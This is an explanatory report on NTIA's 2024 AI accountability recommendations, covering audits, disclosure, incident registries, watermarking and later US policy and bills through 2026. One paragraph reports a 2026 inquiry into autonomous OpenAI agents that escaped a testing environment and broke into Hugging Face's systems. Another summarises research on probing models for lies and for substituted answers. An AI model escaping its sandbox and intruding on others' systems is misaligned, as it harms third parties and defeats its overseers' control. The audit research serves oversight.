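# The NTIA AI Accountability Policy Report of March 2024

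## How the report was made and what it recommends

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the U.S. Department of Commerce, published a policy report on how to hold the makers and users of artificial intelligence to account. NTIA used "accountability" to mean that those who build or use an AI system must be able to show others that it deserves trust, and must face consequences when it does not. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) made eight recommendations, all to the federal government. Ellen P. Goodman, the principal author, was NTIA's senior adviser for algorithmic justice, according to the law firm DWT's briefing *Department of Commerce's NTIA Sets Sights on Developing Federal AI Accountability Policies* (2023).

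NTIA is the president's principal adviser on telecommunications and information policy. Its earlier policy work includes studies of data privacy and civil rights, and of transparency about software components. It cannot turn any of the report's eight recommendations into law, order an audit, fine a developer or write a binding rule for AI companies. Regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission have such powers within their own fields, and Congress can create new ones. The report's effect therefore depends on whether those with authority act on its advice.

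### The request for comment

Alan Davidson, then head of NTIA, opened the project with a speech at the University of Pittsburgh on 11 April 2023 (Davidson, 2023, *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson AI Accountability*). Two days later, NTIA published its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The request invited anyone to submit written answers to its 34 questions by 12 June.

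NTIA asked many practical questions, such as what audits cost and who should pay for them, what records developers should keep, and whether rules should differ by industry. It also asked whether accountability measures might hinder the development of trustworthy AI or burden American developers, and whether they could have any real effect without legal standards and enforceable limits on risk.

NTIA drew on the example of financial auditing. Investors seldom inspect a company's books themselves, relying instead on an outside accountant, and NTIA hoped that audits and certifications could give the public similar grounds for trusting an AI system. Benton Institute's *NTIA wants ‘the whole lifecycle of accountability’ to assess AI systems* recounts that Davidson was still making this comparison while his staff worked on the report.

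NTIA knew that the analogy was loose. In its notice, it contrasted financial auditing, where practice is fairly uniform, with assurance of companies' environmental and social conduct, where standards vary widely, and it expected AI to look mixed for some time. AI auditors in 2023 mostly lacked the kind of settled rules that accountants check the books against, and NTIA doubted that anyone could write such rules for some goals, such as those that depend on contested moral judgments. It also cited researchers' warning that an audit with too narrow a scope can create a false sense of assurance.

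### Who answered

NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 written comments a few days after the deadline. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the web version of the report's introduction, gives a final figure of "over 1,440" unique comments. An NTIA employee read every one. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves, and about 175 came from organizations or their representatives. Of the second group, about 48% came from industry, including trade associations, 37% from nonprofit advocates, and 15% from universities and other research bodies. A few elected and other government officials also wrote.

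Individuals and organizations raised different concerns. About 47% of the individuals, or nearly 600 people, objected that developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) were training on copyrighted work without getting the owners' consent, paying them or crediting them. Other individuals feared that criminals would exploit AI, or doubted the credibility of the people building it and making policy for it. More than 90% of the organizations raised data protection and privacy.

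NTIA largely did not address copyright. The Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office were already studying it, and a third agency might have added little. But copyright was the most common complaint in the individual comments, and no recommendation addresses it, so anyone who reads the report as a summary of what commenters wanted will be misled on this point.

A record like this one is good evidence of which arguments exist and who makes them. For instance, Google DeepMind favored regulation by each industry's existing regulator, with guidance from a central agency, while researchers at Boston University and the University of Chicago wanted a new body to set baseline rules for everyone. Positions recorded under the commenter's own name stay useful for years.

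The 47% figure is poor evidence of public opinion because it covers only people who had heard of the request and cared enough to answer. No one can infer from it what share of Americans object to training on copyrighted work. Goodman cited a Pew Research Center survey when referring to misgivings among the general public. NTIA also did not report a tally for most of the positions it described. The chapter on areas of agreement covers views that NTIA says a "significant plurality (if not majority)" held, and "many commenters" there could mean twenty or a hundred. The chapter's footnotes cite organizations far more often than individuals, though individuals sent nearly nine in ten of the comments.

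Three of those areas of agreement, all of which NTIA accepted, shaped the report. Commenters generally wanted obligations to rise with risk, and one of them, Guardian Assembly, proposed a "baseline plus" scheme in which every system meets a minimum standard and riskier ones carry extra duties. Many thought responsibility should fall on both developers, who design a model or system, and deployers, who use it in a particular setting. They also wanted rules to fit each industry, with enough central expertise in government to help regulators that lacked it.

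### The accountability chain

NTIA organized the material as a chain with three links. The first is information, which consists of disclosures, documentation, and access to the system for people who want to examine it. The second is evaluations, including audits and red-teaming (testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm), which draw on that information. The third is consequences, which are based on the evaluations and may come from courts, regulators, or customers who take their business elsewhere.

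Goodman's example of an information gap is an employer that uses an AI system to help decide whom to hire. The employer may not know whether the people in the training data resemble its applicants. According to a comment from the Institute for Workplace Equality, the two groups may differ because vendors often train such tools on the records of current employees, who, unlike applicants, have already been through a selection process. A pattern that predicts success among employees may therefore not predict it among applicants.

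Suppose a retailer buys a screening tool that the vendor trained on office workers at large firms. At the first link, the vendor tells the retailer what data it used, what it tested and where the tool is likely to perform badly. The retailer can now see the mismatch, which it could not have seen from the tool's scores alone.

The second link is finding out whether a known mismatch does any harm. An outside auditor might run the tool on the retailer's real applicants and compare the results for different groups. The auditor could apply the four-fifths rule, already used in American employment law, under which a selection rate for one group below 80% of the rate for the most successful group counts as a warning of discrimination. If the tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 70%, and the retailer would need to explain the difference.

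The third link is the consequences that follow the audit. A rejected applicant may sue, a regulator may open a case, or the retailer may cancel the contract and other buyers may hear why. Without the prospect of such consequences, the vendor has little reason to act on the audit and fix the tool. NTIA likewise wrote that disclosure, the first link, does not make a company accountable on its own.

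The retailer also has to tell the vendor how the tool behaves in use, or the vendor cannot correct its product. Sometimes the information needed for an audit does not exist or is out of reach. In its request, NTIA had pointed out that a newly built hiring tool has no track record to audit, and that a vendor may hold data from other customers that the employer cannot see. It had also noted that some vendors deliberately collect little data to protect privacy, which makes an audit harder.

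The chain is a way of arranging policies, and NTIA did not present it as a tested theory. NTIA left some of the details of how the links should connect in practice, such as how a court should treat an audit that found no problems, to further work.

### The eight recommendations

NTIA grouped its eight recommendations into guidance (the first three), support (the next two), and regulatory requirements (the last three).

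1. Federal agencies should work with interested parties to write guidelines for AI audits and for the people who perform them.
2. Agencies should work with the same parties to improve standard disclosures about AI systems, for example through model cards and system cards, in which developers describe a system's uses, tests and limits.
3. Agencies should help develop recommendations on how existing liability rules apply to AI and, as needed, on how to supplement them.
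4. Agencies should pay for the people and tools that independent evaluation needs, among them test datasets, computing power, access for researchers, trained federal staff and work on international standards.
5. Agencies should conduct and fund more research on testing AI, on tools that give researchers access to systems, and on ways to trace where content came from.
6. Agencies should require, as needed, independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk models and systems, meaning those whose failure or misuse could seriously harm people's rights or safety.
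7. The federal government should build up its capacity to deal with AI risks that cut across industries, which could include keeping registries of high-risk systems, harmful incidents and audits.
8. The federal government should require its suppliers, contractors and grantees to follow sound AI governance and assurance practices in the work it pays for.

Four of the eight recommendations are qualified in their headline wording. Numbers 1, 2 and 6 rely on "existing and/or new authorities", which leaves open whether Congress would have to pass a law. Numbers 3 and 6 apply "as needed", which leaves agencies to decide whether the need ever arises. Number 7 also has an "as needed" in its explanatory text. So on mandatory evaluation, the question that divided commenters most sharply, NTIA supported requirements but left their extent for others to settle. Number 8 is firmer, probably because the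 government can set terms for its own purchases more easily than for a whole market.

Goodman also told policymakers not to hesitate to consider the recommendations one at a time. This was politically sensible, since nobody expected all eight to pass together, but it fits poorly with the accountability chain. An agency that adopted only the disclosure recommendation would have the first link in the chain, but no consequences would follow from what was disclosed.

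### The NIST framework and Executive Order 14110

Much of the report's vocabulary came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a sister agency in the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. In January 2023 NIST had published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary process for finding, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system. NTIA borrowed the framework's description of trustworthy AI as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST wrote the framework for organizations that want to manage their own risks, and NTIA went on to ask how anyone outside the organization can check the result and what should follow from a bad one.

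President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, four months after the comment period closed and five months before the report came out. The order, a presidential instruction to federal agencies, gave NIST several tasks on testing and evaluating AI. It also required developers of certain very capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks) to disclose information to the government. The accountability project began before the order and did not depend on it. But the report's first recommendation included NIST's tasks under the order in the work on audit guidelines, and the fifth described the new U.S. AI Safety Institute at NIST as a step in the right direction.

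### Federal policy after January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which the law firm Linklaters read as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind some of the work NTIA was counting on. It did not cancel NTIA's report, which was advice and had never drawn its authority from the order.

On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to write a plan for American dominance in AI, according to Paul Hastings, another law firm. The result was the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. Paul Hastings counted more than 90 federal actions in the plan and said it emphasized deregulation, infrastructure and coordinated strategy. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) describes three more orders issued with the plan, which cover the ideological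 neutrality of language models that agencies buy, faster construction of data centers, and AI exports. The plan's stance on regulation conflicts with NTIA's third group of recommendations.

The lead on AI policy had also moved to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which directed the Action Plan and drew on more than 10,000 public comments, about seven times as many as NTIA had received, according to the House Science Committee (2026). NTIA's role became narrower and rather different. Mintz (2026) reports that in February 2026 it held a listening session on unspent broadband money, which Trump's December 2025 order on a national AI framework had made a means of putting pressure on states over their AI laws.

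By mid-2026 the Trump administration had returned to one of NTIA's subjects, the testing of powerful models before release. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking some developers to give the government 30 days to review their most advanced models. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Trump had postponed a broader version in May and that the final order did not require licensing or pre-clearance. That summer, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the arrangements were complete.

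This covers the same subject as the sixth recommendation, but the most important difference is that developers may decline. DWT (2026) traces the government's pre-release testing to the Biden administration's effort to match the AI safety institutes abroad, so NTIA should not be credited with it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which succeeded the institute that NTIA had praised, now does the testing under voluntary agreements with developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, thought that the voluntary scheme could become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

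So far the administration has not described it that way. The White House issued another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September together with an industry accord. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But in June, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) had described a White House that opposes AI regulation yet intervenes in the industry case by case, without clear rules. Members of Congress from both parties proposed that month to write existing federal AI programs into law while overriding state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). By September the two chambers had dozens of AI bills before them, according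 to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

The web page for NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) was still online in April 2026, with all eight recommendations and no notice of withdrawal or archiving. The page for the request for comment was still online in June 2026.

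## Audits and independent evaluation

Four of NTIA's eight recommendations concern evaluation, the middle link of its accountability chain. They cover audit guidelines (1), resources and research (4 and 5), and required evaluations (6). The report uses "audit" only for independent evaluations, so even a thorough evaluation by a company of its own model is a self-assessment.

### Claims and outside criteria

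An auditor can check a system against its maker's claims. If a vendor advertises that its hiring tool predicts job performance with 80% accuracy, the auditor measures the accuracy and reports whether the claim is true. Goodman saw practical advantages in this kind of audit because it tends to produce a yes or a no, and because consumer protection law already punishes false claims. Trail of Bits, a security firm, wanted audits to test systems against verifiable claims instead of accepted benchmarks.

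A company can pass a claims audit more easily by claiming less. The retailer's screening tool in the earlier example passed women at 70% of the rate for men. If the vendor promised only to rank applicants by their resemblance to current staff, the tool could satisfy the audit despite that disparity. The auditor needs a criterion from outside the company, such as the four-fifths rule, to detect the disparity.

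The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, pointed out that a standard for bias audits may have to state how much a system's performance can vary by race or gender before the system counts as biased. Technical standards bodies hesitate to make such choices, and Goodman concluded that lawmakers or regulators must make them. An auditor assessing how much help a chatbot may give someone building a weapon has much less guidance than one examining a hiring tool.

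The AI Accountability Policy Report sets a stricter standard for audits in its recommendations than in its analysis. Its chapter on evaluations says that audits should at least be able to validate a company's claims, and treats broader criteria as optional. Recommendation 1 calls for audits to apply substantive criteria whatever the company claims. The recommendation is the better basis for audit guidelines, because the chapter's looser wording would let a vendor pass by claiming little.

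She also listed five elements that an audit should cover, and called the list incomplete. The table applies them to the retailer's tool.

| Element | What the auditor asks | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Does the system suit its actual use, and do its performance and controls match what the company says? | Does the tool predict success in shop jobs as well as the vendor advertises? |
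| Acceptable risk | Has the company reduced the risks far enough for everyone affected? | Is a selection ratio of 70% tolerable? |
| Data quality | Do the data have a sound origin, and are they relevant and broad enough? | Did the vendor train the tool only on office workers at large firms? |
| Process controls | Does the company consult those affected, monitor the system and fix new risks? Does someone with real power, who did not build or run it, review it? | Who at the retailer can switch the tool off? |
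| Communication | Do the records let an evaluator answer the other questions, and does the company explain the system in plain language? | Do applicants know that software ranked them? |

A narrow audit can cover the claims element alone. Acceptable risk is the hardest of the five elements, because Goodman left the judgment to "independent evaluators and/or appropriate benchmarks". Where no benchmark exists, the auditor decides how much risk the public should bear. ForHumanity, a nonprofit that provides AI audit services, thought audits should stay close to yes-or-no questions if auditors are to be liable for false assurance. Goodman accepted that many early audits would have to weigh several factors instead, and asked auditors to disclose their scope and methods. That is a reasonable stopgap, but it leaves readers with some of the checking they wanted an auditor to do.

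### The dispute over compulsory audits

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told NTIA that adversarial testing before release should be mandatory, either through NIST or by giving researchers access. GovAI, a research organization, wanted developers of foundation models to undergo third-party audits before and after deployment, covering both the model and the company's governance. The AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, called for mandatory audits more generally. It argued that a certificate usually shows only that a company followed guidelines that it or its industry wrote.

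These supporters asked for different laws. Goodman cites Anthropic and GovAI on foundation models that might have dangerous capabilities, and a rule limited to those models would not cover the retailer's hiring tool. The AFL-CIO was concerned about workers, and a mediocre hiring tool may harm them more than a very capable chatbot does.

The trade association TechNet called mandatory third-party audits premature. Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, wanted companies to assess themselves, without uniform requirements for outside assessment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". BSA, a software trade group, proposed as a compromise that the law require internal impact assessments. It warned that companies would look less thoroughly for problems if they had to publish the results.

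Goodman largely granted that AI auditing was immature. She wrote that it might not yet be feasible to require audits of all high-risk systems, and that requirements might need a delayed start. But she expected requirements to make the field mature faster. This has some precedent in the auditing of companies' environmental and social conduct, which became more standardized as governments required or rewarded better reporting. However, researchers whom Goodman quotes feared that certifications of such conduct could become "cheap talk" because nobody was clear about what the auditors were checking. An AI audit requirement that took effect before anyone had agreed on criteria could have the same result, so the delay is important. Goodman set neither a date nor a test for when AI auditing would be ready.

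The AI Accountability Policy Report responds to concerns about cost by suggesting ways to reduce it. Shared, modular standards would save each auditor from inventing a method. Auditors could ask a system specific questions without obtaining all the underlying data, and they could build on a company's internal assessments. Trade associations or government could help smaller firms comply. The report gives no cost estimate of its own to compare with the Chamber of Commerce's, although one commenter, the Certification Working Group, considered audit costs modest compared with development costs. That is plausible for a company training a foundation model but much less so for a small vendor with one hiring product, where the cost objection still has force.

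Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made a different criticism on 27 March 2024, the day the report appeared. She said American policy should help companies recruit people who build and deploy AI, rather than steer money toward "auditors and lawyers". According to ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), she preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster.

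Omaar had a point about resources, since NTIA's own evidence shows that people who can evaluate AI are scarce. Voluntary frameworks are also easier to revise than regulations. But her proposal depends on companies paying for outside scrutiny without a legal requirement, and several commenters doubted that they would. One of them, Protofect, saw few incentives for external audits unless a law or client requires them. Goodman also cited critics of voluntary cybersecurity standards, who argued that these gave companies too little reason to comply. Her claim that good evaluation could help AI development is harder to assess, since she supported it mainly with congressional testimony comparing governance to the brakes that let a driver go fast.

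### Licensing the most capable models

Some AI companies were willing to go further than audits. OpenAI supported licensing for future generations of the most capable foundation models but favored voluntary commitments on matters such as pre-release testing. Microsoft described a license that would involve advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments, testing by internal and external experts, and several checkpoints.

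Engine, which represents startups, warned that licensing would create a "regulatory moat" around established companies. Another commenter, ICLE, noted that a developer might have to wait for permission even to correct an error in a product already on the market.

Goodman thought it impractical to certify every AI system before release. She asked for the idea to be considered further for certain high-risk systems, and said its benefits had to be weighed against keeping the market easy to enter. She pointed to the Food and Drug Administration, which exempts most low-risk medical devices from review before sale, requires notification for most medium-risk ones, and requires approval for most of the riskiest. She did not say where AI models should fall on this scale.

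Engine's objection is weaker against the narrow license OpenAI proposed than against a broad one, because few startups can afford to train the models a narrow license would cover. The objection gets stronger if the threshold stays fixed while training gets cheaper, since smaller firms would then need licenses too.

### Who would do the auditing

A legal requirement for audits achieves little if hardly anyone is competent and independent enough to conduct them. GovAI told NTIA that only a few people and organizations could audit the most advanced models, and Anthropic said that red-teaming talent was in private labs. Nondisclosure agreements can also keep outside testers from publishing what they find.

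CDT also feared that auditors would become captive to the companies paying them, because companies would avoid rigorous auditors and hire those who did superficial work. A related danger is "audit-washing", a term Goodman and Julia Trehu coined in 2023 for using weak criteria to misrepresent a system. Even an honest auditor who applies an easy test chosen by the client will produce a misleading certificate.

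Stricter independence rules would help against capture. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, an auditor's independence depends partly on what services it sold to the platform during the previous 12 months. Data & Society, a research institute, suggested paying for assurance work from other sources. Yet strict rules shrink an already small pool of auditors, which could raise prices, while loose rules enlarge the pool but lower its quality. Goodman acknowledged this dilemma without resolving it. She hoped that certification programs and training would eventually produce enough good auditors, and wanted the government to be able to conduct evaluations itself as a backstop.

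Reading the standards costs money. Goodman added up the prices of eleven that commenters had cited, ten from the international bodies ISO and IEC and one from the engineers' association IEEE, and the total was more than $1,700. That may be a significant expense for a small civil society group, though not for a large company. ISO and IEC usually take about three years to turn a proposal into a published standard, and at least one AI standard was closed to people outside the ISO system while it was being developed. Goodman wanted government to help small civil society groups obtain the standards and take part in writing them.

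Recommendations 4 and 5 address these shortages. Goodman called for training and federal hiring, and asked Congress to fund the U.S. AI Safety Institute and establish the National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing power, datasets and testing tools. She also wanted research on, among other things, how to open systems to outsiders without exposing private data or sensitive parts of a model.

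### How much access an auditor needs

Goodman thought the access an evaluator needs depends on the question. An evaluator looking for discrimination may need only black-box access, meaning a system's inputs and outputs, but someone asking what a criminal could do with a stolen model needs far more access. ARC, an organization that evaluated models for dangerous capabilities, wanted auditors to have the same access as a thief who had taken the model's architecture and parameters. It cited the New York Federal Reserve's practice of placing a team inside every major bank in the city.

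Later research supports Goodman's view and makes it more exact. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulates auditors with small neural networks called probes. It measures how well the probes performed with different levels of access to a model, numbers of queries and probe sizes. Where two combinations of these resources gave equally good audits, an auditor could trade one resource for another.

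One experiment measured fairness in 1,650 small classifiers, using a probe to estimate the size of the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a tool's average prediction were 0.50 for men and 0.35 for women, the difference would be 0.15. Each estimate used between 4 and 100 queries. Data and computing power improved the estimates more than deeper access did.

Access was decisive, however, when the developer might be cheating. In an experiment with 1,500 classifiers, the probe was used to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query or substituted its answer to a different input. Access to the model's early internal layers helped most. Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detection on four large language models. Access to one internal layer was crucial, while more data and computing power helped modestly. Further access did not always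 help with kinds of lies absent from the probe's training data.

These were laboratory exercises on tiny classifiers with five input features each, and real auditors may have better methods than the probes. Still, the findings bear on recommendation 4. Public datasets and computing power can make up for limited access when an auditor is measuring discrimination by an honest company, but they are a poor substitute when the auditor has reason to distrust the company's answers, which is when an independent audit is most useful.

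External investigators had very little access in a 2026 inquiry into autonomous OpenAI agents that had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers conducted the inquiry, the only external one, over six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Such an inquiry can establish some facts, but it falls well short of the audit Goodman described.

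### The financial model

Goodman looked to financial auditing for institutions that might ease some of these problems. In the United States, a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides whether to recognize them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms and sets auditing standards. Congress created it in 2002 after scandals at Enron and other companies, and the SEC supervises it.

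Goodman assembled a version for AI from the comments. A federal regulator would oversee standards across industries, and oversight boards would train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. Public companies that build or use AI would assess their own risk controls every year, and an auditor would attest to the assessment. She presented these as ideas worth considering. Recommendation 1 includes some of them, among them auditor certification and a way for regulators to recognize it, but not an oversight board.

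The comparison with financial auditing is weak because financial auditors review statements that the law requires management to make, in a form set by accounting rules, while AI developers in 2024 could mostly choose what to claim. Copying the audits without requiring such statements would therefore let vendors avoid scrutiny by claiming little. The oversight board is more useful to borrow because it inspects the auditors, which directly addresses auditor capture.

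### Laws and bills since the report

New York City passed Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, in December 2021. This was more than a year before NTIA asked for comments, so NTIA did not prompt the law. Goyal and colleagues count it, along with laws in California and the European Union, as part of a movement toward required audits. Goodman mentions it only in a footnote.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, runs a voluntary federal testing program that gives the government some of the evaluation capacity NTIA wanted under recommendation 4. The program includes none of the mandatory measures in recommendation 6.

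In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

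Obernolte introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, among other duties that vary with the developer's size. The bill resembles recommendation 6, but Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that its immediate source was the June draft. It is also narrower. Goodman wanted to judge risk by how and where people use a system, whereas the bill's sponsors focus on the largest developers and most advanced models. The bill would give Anthropic and GovAI much of what they asked for in 2023, but would not cover the hiring tools that concerned the AFL-CIO.

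A senior OpenAI executive has endorsed a bill that would require third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had previously told NTIA that it favored voluntary commitments on testing. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the bill a meaningful step but argued that oversight would start too late unless companies kept records as events happened and verification was independent. By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

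In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their most advanced models. They would have to report any imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill within 72 hours of finding it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

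Under the draft, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results. This rules out the crudest form of capture but does not address CDT's 2023 objection about whom companies choose to hire. If developers also select their evaluators, they can pay a strict one in full and never hire it again.

Critics focused on the limits on what the government could do with a bad result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Anthropic defended the proposals as sensible policies it had advocated since June, but agreed within days to revise the draft, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). In late November,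 Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements for frontier developers as proposals.

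## Disclosure, documentation and incident reporting

An auditor can check a company's claims only if the company has made some. Under recommendation 2, federal agencies would work with interested parties to standardize what AI companies disclose. Goodman wrote that this could begin without legislation, although a law might speed it up. She wanted agencies to support NIST's work on a baseline set of disclosures, and to get government suppliers, contractors and grantees to commit to making those disclosures.

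### Who lacks information

The retailer in the hiring example did not know whose records the vendor had used to train its tool. NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024), a chapter of the report, describes how developers can also lack information about what happens to their systems after release. For instance, the developer of an image generator can't do much about deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) until it learns how others have adapted the generator and what has gone wrong.

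The people affected by an AI system often know the least about it. A rejected job applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her will not think to use the rights that employment law already gives her. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to tell applicants about such tools, but most places had no similar rule when NTIA wrote its report. Databricks, a data and AI company, argued that any duty to inform people should fall on the deployer, because the deployer exposes them to the system. That makes sense for the notice, but the deployer can explain the tool only as well as the vendor has explained it to them.

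For Goodman, the value of disclosure depends on what others can do with it. If the vendor published the 70% selection ratio, the retailer could buy a different tool. The applicant cannot choose the retailer's software, so the figure helps her only if a court or regulator will act on it.

### What the documents contain

NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) covers several kinds of document that developers were already publishing voluntarily. A datasheet describes a training dataset's purpose, contents, collection process and suitable uses. A model card describes a single model's intended uses and foreseeable unintended uses, its performance for different groups and settings, its training and evaluation data, and ethical caveats.

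A system card covers a whole product, which may combine several models. It can show step by step how the product turns an input into a ranking or prediction. OpenAI told NTIA that documents should usually cover systems, because a model's effects also depend on usage policies, access controls and monitoring. Many developers add a technical report, which describes training and capabilities at greater length.

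A datasheet would show the retailer that the vendor had used office workers' records. A model card would give the pass rates for men and women, and a system card would describe how the tool's scores lead to a rejection.

The applicant is unlikely to read any of these. For people like her, NTIA suggested an AI "nutrition label" modeled on food labels, and reproduced an example by Twilio, a communications software company. According to FedScoop, the fields on such a label include the base model, the model type, how long the company keeps data, and whether there is a "human in the loop". Food labels are useful partly because regulators define each line. Without such definitions, a retailer could truthfully put "yes" for human involvement whether a recruiter reads every application or only clicks to approve the software's list. NTIA recognized that standards might have to specify what a label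 contains, but it did not draft any.

### Why readers could not compare them

Developers often cited a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues as the basis for their model cards. NTIA compared the documents for five language models and showed that they still differed greatly. The differences were especially clear for training data.

| Model | What the developer published about training data |
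|---|---|
| LLaMA (Meta, March 2023) | Percentages by source, such as 67% from CCNet, a collection of web pages, and 4.5% from the code site GitHub |
| Llama 2 (Meta, July 2023) | A "new mix" of publicly available data, with none from Meta's own products |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Public and licensed data, with an explicit refusal to give details of the dataset, model size or computing power |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | Little detail, although the card discussed intended uses and known limitations |
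| BLOOMZ (BigScience, a research project) | A separate card describing the specific data sources |

A company choosing among these models could find out how much computer code was used to train LLaMA but not how much was used to train its successor, which Meta released four months later. Google had published a card for PaLM 2 but no document for Bard, the chatbot built on it. NTIA's main complaint was that readers could not tell why information was missing. The developer might be hiding it or might not have it, or the information might not be important for that system.

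Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, told NTIA that long model and system cards were important but did not serve users or affected communities. Data & Society called documentation practices "voluntary, scattered, and wholly unsynchronized". NTIA wanted common formats and suggested the government could make disclosures easier to find, as the SEC does with EDGAR, its public database of company filings.

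### Keeping records

An auditor or court may later need a company's internal records, even if the company never publishes them. In NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), commenters wanted developers to record their design choices, the composition of training data, the system's controls and the test results for each version. One commenter, Audit AI, proposed keeping everything needed to train the model again, including the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Protofect wanted deployers to record what they changed before putting a system into use and any problems that followed.

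Commenters disagreed about how long to keep these records. The law firm DLA Piper suggested three years after a system is retired, and a group of music industry associations wanted at least seven. If the vendor had retired its hiring tool in 2024, it could discard the records in 2027 under DLA Piper's proposal but would have to keep them until at least 2031 under the associations' proposal. NTIA agreed that companies should keep records throughout development and use and for some years afterward, but did not say how many. It could have named a minimum period without waiting for the science of AI evaluation to mature.

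### Incidents and registries

NTIA's *AI Output Disclosures* (2024) argues that the incident database proposed in recommendation 7 should include incidents that harmed nobody. Suppose the vendor discovers that an update would have rejected every applicant over 50, and withdraws it in time. No one has lost a job, but other vendors could learn from the mistake.

Companies have little reason to report such events voluntarily, and NTIA accepted that filling the database might require incentives or legal duties. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) started a trial monitor in November 2023 that drew on incidents reported in the international media. Such a monitor will miss the vendor's withdrawn update, because no journalist would have heard of it.

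The proposed registry of high-risk uses had some precedents. Federal agencies were already listing their own uses of AI online, and California, Connecticut and Texas had passed laws requiring inventories of state agencies' systems. These lists covered only government uses, so they would not include a private retailer's hiring tool. Microsoft thought a national registry could give people without technical training an overview of each system and its safeguards. NTIA warned that entries must not help attackers find a system's weaknesses.

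### Labels and watermarks

NTIA also treated the provenance of AI-generated content, meaning its origin, as a matter for disclosure. One method is for a camera maker or news organization to attach a digitally signed record of where an image came from and how it has been edited. Software can then detect whether anyone has since altered the image or the record. But anyone can copy the image without the signature.

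A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the content. Google DeepMind's SynthID, for example, slightly changes an image's pixels in a way that software can detect but people cannot see. For text, researchers have proposed making a model slightly favor certain words. If those words normally make up half of any text, a 200-word passage would contain about 100 of them, and finding 140 would be very strong evidence of a watermark. Finding 7 in a 10-word passage would prove little, because that often happens by chance. Detection of watermarked text therefore gives a probability, and short passages are the hardest to judge.

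A social media site can use either method to decide when to show a label. But the companies that create, distribute and display content must first agree on technical standards, which NTIA expected to be difficult. Watermarking is a particular problem for open-source models, because watermarks often rely on keeping some information secret from people who want to remove them, and the developer of an open-source model may be unable to keep that information secret. A picture with a valid signature can still convey a false message. If signatures become common, people may also distrust genuine pictures that lack one.

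### The case for disclosing less

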